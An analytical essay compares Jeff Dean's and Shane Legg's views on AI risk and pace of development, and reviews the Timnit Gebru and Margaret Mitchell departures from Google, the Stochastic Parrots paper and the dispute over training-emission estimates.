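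The company built its own systems for recording code changes and scheduling experiments, and Dean wrote that these give it complete control over when and where experiments run. It could use the same systems to require human approval for risky changes or to stop an experiment.

Dean did not discuss such safeguards, or the dangers of self-improving AI, in the launch thread or the December announcement. Both were addressed largely to potential recruits and investors, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks or what the company does internally. Only 18 months before he founded the company, he had acknowledged that AI could take over.

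Dean told the New York Times that the founders might make decisions against the company's purely financial interests, which could be relevant to AI risk. Such decisions could include holding back a profitable system that seemed dangerous, but they could equally include working on a disease that offers no profit. According to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), Dean said he chose a public benefit corporation to advance science and share the results.

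### Where they agree and differ

Both men accept that people could lose control of AI and think technical work can reduce the danger, but Legg gives the threat much more weight. He ranked it above every other risk of the century and has signed a public statement about extinction. Dean has described an AI takeover as one of several bad outcomes that engineers and policymakers should try to avoid. Neither has published an overall probability that AI will cause extinction, as opposed to the probability if someone builds it badly.

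Dean and Legg differ most visibly over pace. Legg wants AI capabilities to wait for safety, at least in principle, while Dean's company, Discovery Loop, aims to speed up discovery, starting with discoveries about AI. Dean could still support slowing work on the most advanced models, since someone can consistently want faster medical research and slower AI development. But Discovery Loop plans to speed up medical research by speeding up AI development, which makes the two hard to separate.

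Legg has endorsed restricting access to dangerous abilities to limit misuse. Dean's aim of sharing results could conflict with this, because a system that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons. Dean could share most results and withhold the dangerous ones, but he hasn't explained in the company's public announcements who would decide which results are dangerous.

Dean has been clearer than Legg about regulation. He sees a role for policy but has warned against overregulation. Legg told Patel that society should decide which ethics an AI follows, and he was open to slower releases, but he didn't say whether governments should have the power to enforce either.

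### The objection that they built it

Patel suggested to Legg that people who went into AI to make it safer might have done more to speed it up. Legg accepted that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities but thought it hard to say by how much. He said that the field was much bigger than one company and that DeepMind had not created ImageNet, the image collection that helped attract investment to neural networks. Researchers often found that someone else was about to publish the same idea, so he expected that many of DeepMind's advances would have happened soon anyway.

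Legg also said that DeepMind had a safety group from early on. The subject was so unfashionable then that the company's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared it would damage his career. Legg thought that an AGI company publishing safety research had given the field some credibility.

The two halves of this defence are in tension, because if others would soon have made DeepMind's technical advances, they might soon have made safety respectable too. Legg could reply that few others were trying to, which seems true of 2013. But DeepMind also affected its rivals' behaviour. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first, and the competition between the two companies has come to resemble the arms race Legg feared in 2011.

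The same objection applies to Dean, whose chips, software and models helped make modern AI possible. His 2024 paper suggests one possible reply, that the people who build a technology are well placed to steer it. That is a reasonable argument for staying involved, but a weaker one for going faster. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the same extinction statement as Legg, has invested in Dean's company, Discovery Loop. His investment shows that someone can fear advanced AI and still back the company, but it is little evidence of how safe the company's work is.

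## The dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell under Dean

In 2020, Dean ran Google's AI research division, which included a team that studied the harms AI could cause. Both of the team's leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left by the end of February 2021. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its rules, but both women rejected its account. Dean's message to staff about Gebru is public, so readers can compare it with other accounts.

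### The ethical AI team

Most of the detail about the team comes from Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), a Wired article that relies heavily on Gebru's and Mitchell's recollections. Mitchell joined Google in 2016 from Microsoft, where she had worked on an app that described pictures to blind people. She had noticed that one of her systems labelled a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". In late 2017 she formed a small group at Google to study such problems.

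Gebru became co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team in September 2018. Dean and Samy Bengio, a senior Google Brain researcher, had encouraged her to consider joining Brain when they met her at a workshop for Black AI researchers. She was already well known for her study, with Joy Buolamwini, of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women.

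The team had about a dozen members and reported to Bengio. It persuaded Gmail's engineers to stop the service from suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a "he", and it helped convince Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for approved media customers. Mitchell, Gebru and seven others also devised model cards, short documents that list the conditions in which an AI model works well or badly. Google's cloud division adopted them.

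Both women also complained about how Google treated women and Black employees. After they met Dean in late 2018, Google promoted Gebru, and Dean later let Mitchell change supervisors. Some colleagues found Gebru too ready to confront people. Gebru and another woman warned Dean about a male researcher who had previously been accused of sexual harassment. According to Simonite, managers didn't appear to act until several people at Google had also accused him, though Google says it investigated as soon as it received reports. This history makes it hard to know how much of what followed was about a research paper.

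### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru began writing a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell, three other Google researchers and one of Bender's students joined them. In the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), they reviewed existing research, without running new experiments, to consider whether developers should keep building larger language models.

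"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed the electricity and money needed to train large models. The paper argued that the expense shuts out poorer researchers, and that the emissions do most harm to people who gain little from the models. It gave the example of the Maldives, where rising seas threaten people whose language the big developers had mostly ignored.

Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of web text isn't a fair sample of what people think. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. Filtering could make the problem worse. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which would also remove a lot of writing by gay and transgender people. They recommended collecting only as much text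 as developers could afford to document.

The title refers to their argument that a language model learns which words tend to go together but has no access to what the words mean. Readers assume someone meant something by a fluent text, so they may trust it when they shouldn't. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

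The argument about meaning is the most disputable part of the paper. Legg, for example, rates prediction much more highly than the paper does. But the points about cost and biased data would hold even if the models fully understood language.

### From the draft to Gebru's departure

In October 2020 Dean wrote Gebru a glowing annual review and encouraged her to help make Google's language software consistent with its AI principles. When she told him about her draft paper, he replied that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it.

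In late November Megan Kacholia, Bengio's manager, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November. Kacholia gave Bengio a list of objections that he could read aloud to Gebru but not send her. By Gebru's account, the objections were that the paper was too bleak and treated some topics "casually", and the list included no requests for specific changes. She sent back six pages of questions and replies. On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would comply.

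Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team.

The other email went to a list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full, along with Dean's message to staff. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because leaders faced "zero accountability" and nothing changed. She suggested they work on holding leaders accountable and consider outside pressure, such as from Congress.

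Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December, rejecting the deal and ending Gebru's employment. Dean wrote to staff the next morning. His account and Gebru's differ on almost every point:

| | Dean's account | Gebru's account |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The authors gave one day's notice instead of two weeks, then submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers | She sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment and told the publicity and policy staff before writing it |
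| Reason for withdrawal | The paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias | Google was silencing her, and nobody would discuss what she could change |
| End of employment | She resigned, and Google accepted | Dean fired her for her email to colleagues |

### Resignation or dismissal

Both accounts of the review could be true, since Gebru could have circulated the draft for weeks and still filed the formal request a day before the deadline. Dean also acknowledged that somebody had approved the paper for submission, so if that approval came too soon, the authors weren't the only ones at fault.

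Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the decision on the paper, so he was responsible for it, regardless of who objected first. His reasons are not very convincing, because authors can usually fix missing citations in an afternoon, and other Google researchers told Simonite that they could normally work through managers' objections. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. Google said it shared so little of the feedback because managers feared Gebru would spread it around the company.

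Platformer didn't publish Gebru's email to Kacholia, but the two sides describe its main condition similarly. Dean wrote that Gebru had offered to "work on an end date" if Google refused her demands. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru said she had asked to negotiate that date after her vacation. Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", partly because her message to colleagues was not how Google expected a manager to behave.

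Gebru had offered to resign later, but Google removed her at once, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. In his message to staff, Dean did not mention that Google had brought the date forward or that it had cited her conduct. He also told them that she had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes, without mentioning what she wanted them to do instead.

The emails don't show who made the final decision or why. Gebru named Dean in a tweet that NDTV quoted, but Kacholia sent the notice. Google may have wanted to protect a profitable technology from criticism, to get rid of a manager it found difficult, or both. Gebru also blamed racism and sexism, which the emails can't prove or rule out.

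### Protest and Mitchell's dismissal

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a letter of protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The signatories accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship", according to Gizmodo. On 9 December, Pichai told all staff in writing that he was sorry Gebru's departure had led some to question their place at Google, Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) reported. He promised a review. He called her exit neither a firing nor a resignation, according to CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar*. Gebru's team asked Pichai to reinstate her and move Kacholia to another post.

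Mitchell wrote a program to search her work email for notes on incidents that she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of several violations, including "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees".

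Mitchell tweeted that firing Gebru had traumatised the team and that Google was increasingly punishing team members for that trauma, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both sides could be describing the same files, because notes on colleagues' behaviour could contain private data about them. Google's statement didn't identify the documents, so outsiders can't judge whether firing her was proportionate. There is also less evidence of Dean's involvement in this decision than in the one about the paper.

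The day before, Google had put Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI, AFP reported. Croak, who had earlier told Gebru that the paper sounded interesting, took over what remained of the team. Bengio resigned after 14 years working on AI at Google and went to Apple.

Dean told staff that the review of Gebru's departure was over and that he was sorry the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". Top executives' performance reviews would now consider progress on diversity, which partly provided the accountability Gebru had asked for. He also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities.

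A Google source told Simonite that, in practice, papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. That might spare authors a surprise after submission, but it also gave more say to people with a commercial interest in the results. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, had already complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's technology.

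Bender and colleagues published their paper in March 2021. Gebru kept her name on it, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender and colleagues noted that an employer had made some authors remove their names. In her lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) later identified the three omitted authors as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

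### The dispute over training emissions

Dean objected so often to the paper's third section, on energy, that colleagues joked about carving the complaint on his gravestone. The section included a figure from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who estimated that a neural architecture search at Google emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In such a search, a computer tests thousands of neural network designs to find a good one.

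In April 2021 Dean and eight co-authors, including Quoc Le, now a co-founder of Discovery Loop, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, reached it in two steps:

| Assumption | Processor-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size test models on ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre (Strubell) | About 2.2 million | 284 tonnes |
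| The small test models that Google really used, on the same kind of chips | About 118,000 | 15.2 tonnes |
| The small test models on Google's own chips in its own data centre | About 33,000 | 3.2 tonnes |

The search had saved time by training small versions of the designs and enlarging only the best ones. Each training step used a smaller network and an eighth as much data, which cut the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Google's more efficient equipment accounted for the remaining factor of about five.

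Strubell later accepted in a Twitter thread that Dean's numbers were "technically more correct", but attributed this mainly to Google's private data. The private data explains only the smaller part of the gap. Google's researchers had described the small stand-ins in their published paper, although Patterson and colleagues admitted that the necessary details were scattered across several subsections.

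The correction appeared a month after Bender and colleagues' paper, so they could not have cited it. But they described the 284 tonnes as the result of a training procedure, when it was an estimate for a search that Google ran once and whose result anyone could reuse. Training the model that the search found emitted 2.4 kilograms on Google's equipment, according to Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*.

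Dean was right about the example, but his own paper also supports the broader worry. Patterson, Dean and their colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the number they had just corrected, while training a large Google translation model that used only a small part of its network at a time emitted 4.3 tonnes. They called several of the issues that Bender and Gebru had raised "legitimate" and, like them, wanted researchers to report energy use and judge models partly on efficiency.

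In a follow-up, Dean, Patterson and others predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Strubell disputed this on a podcast hosted by Bender and Alex Hanna, who had worked for Gebru at Google. Strubell argued that cheaper training encourages people to train more, so total emissions can rise even as each run becomes cleaner (Bender and Hanna, 2023, *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models*). Another guest, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that clean electricity reduces emissions without reducing the energy a model needs.

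Bender added that renewable power used by a data centre isn't available for anything else. Patterson and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that Google's purchases pay for new wind and solar farms. That is a good answer where the new supply keeps up with demand. Strubell's objection is harder to answer, because measurements of individual models can't show how many models people will train.

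### How Dean responded to criticism

In May 2021 Dean told CNET that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Neither this statement nor his apology for a lack of sensitivity conceded that he had been wrong about the paper. Gebru, by then raising money for an independent research institute, had given up on changing Google from inside.

Strubell, who had made the 2019 estimate as a graduate student, also complained in the thread that Dean kept bringing up the mistake on Twitter even when it was barely relevant. Strubell worked part-time at Google from 2020 and said, without giving details, that "unnerving" dealings with Dean and Patterson had contributed to a decision to leave. The relationship wasn't wholly hostile, since Patterson and colleagues had thanked Strubell for suggestions on their paper.

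Dean doesn't seem to have objected to critical research in general. He helped recruit Gebru, praised her work and, by his own account, ran a division that had approved dozens of papers by her and her colleagues. He later accepted some of what she had argued for about executives' accountability and reporting energy use. But when she refused to withdraw a paper without knowing who had objected to it, he defended the decision and the secrecy around it.

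Gebru's case alone can't show how Dean usually treated critics. It involved a disputed paper, an ultimatum and an angry email to colleagues, and any of these might have caused trouble on its own. A better test would be whether his division blocked papers critical of Google's products more often than other papers with similar faults.
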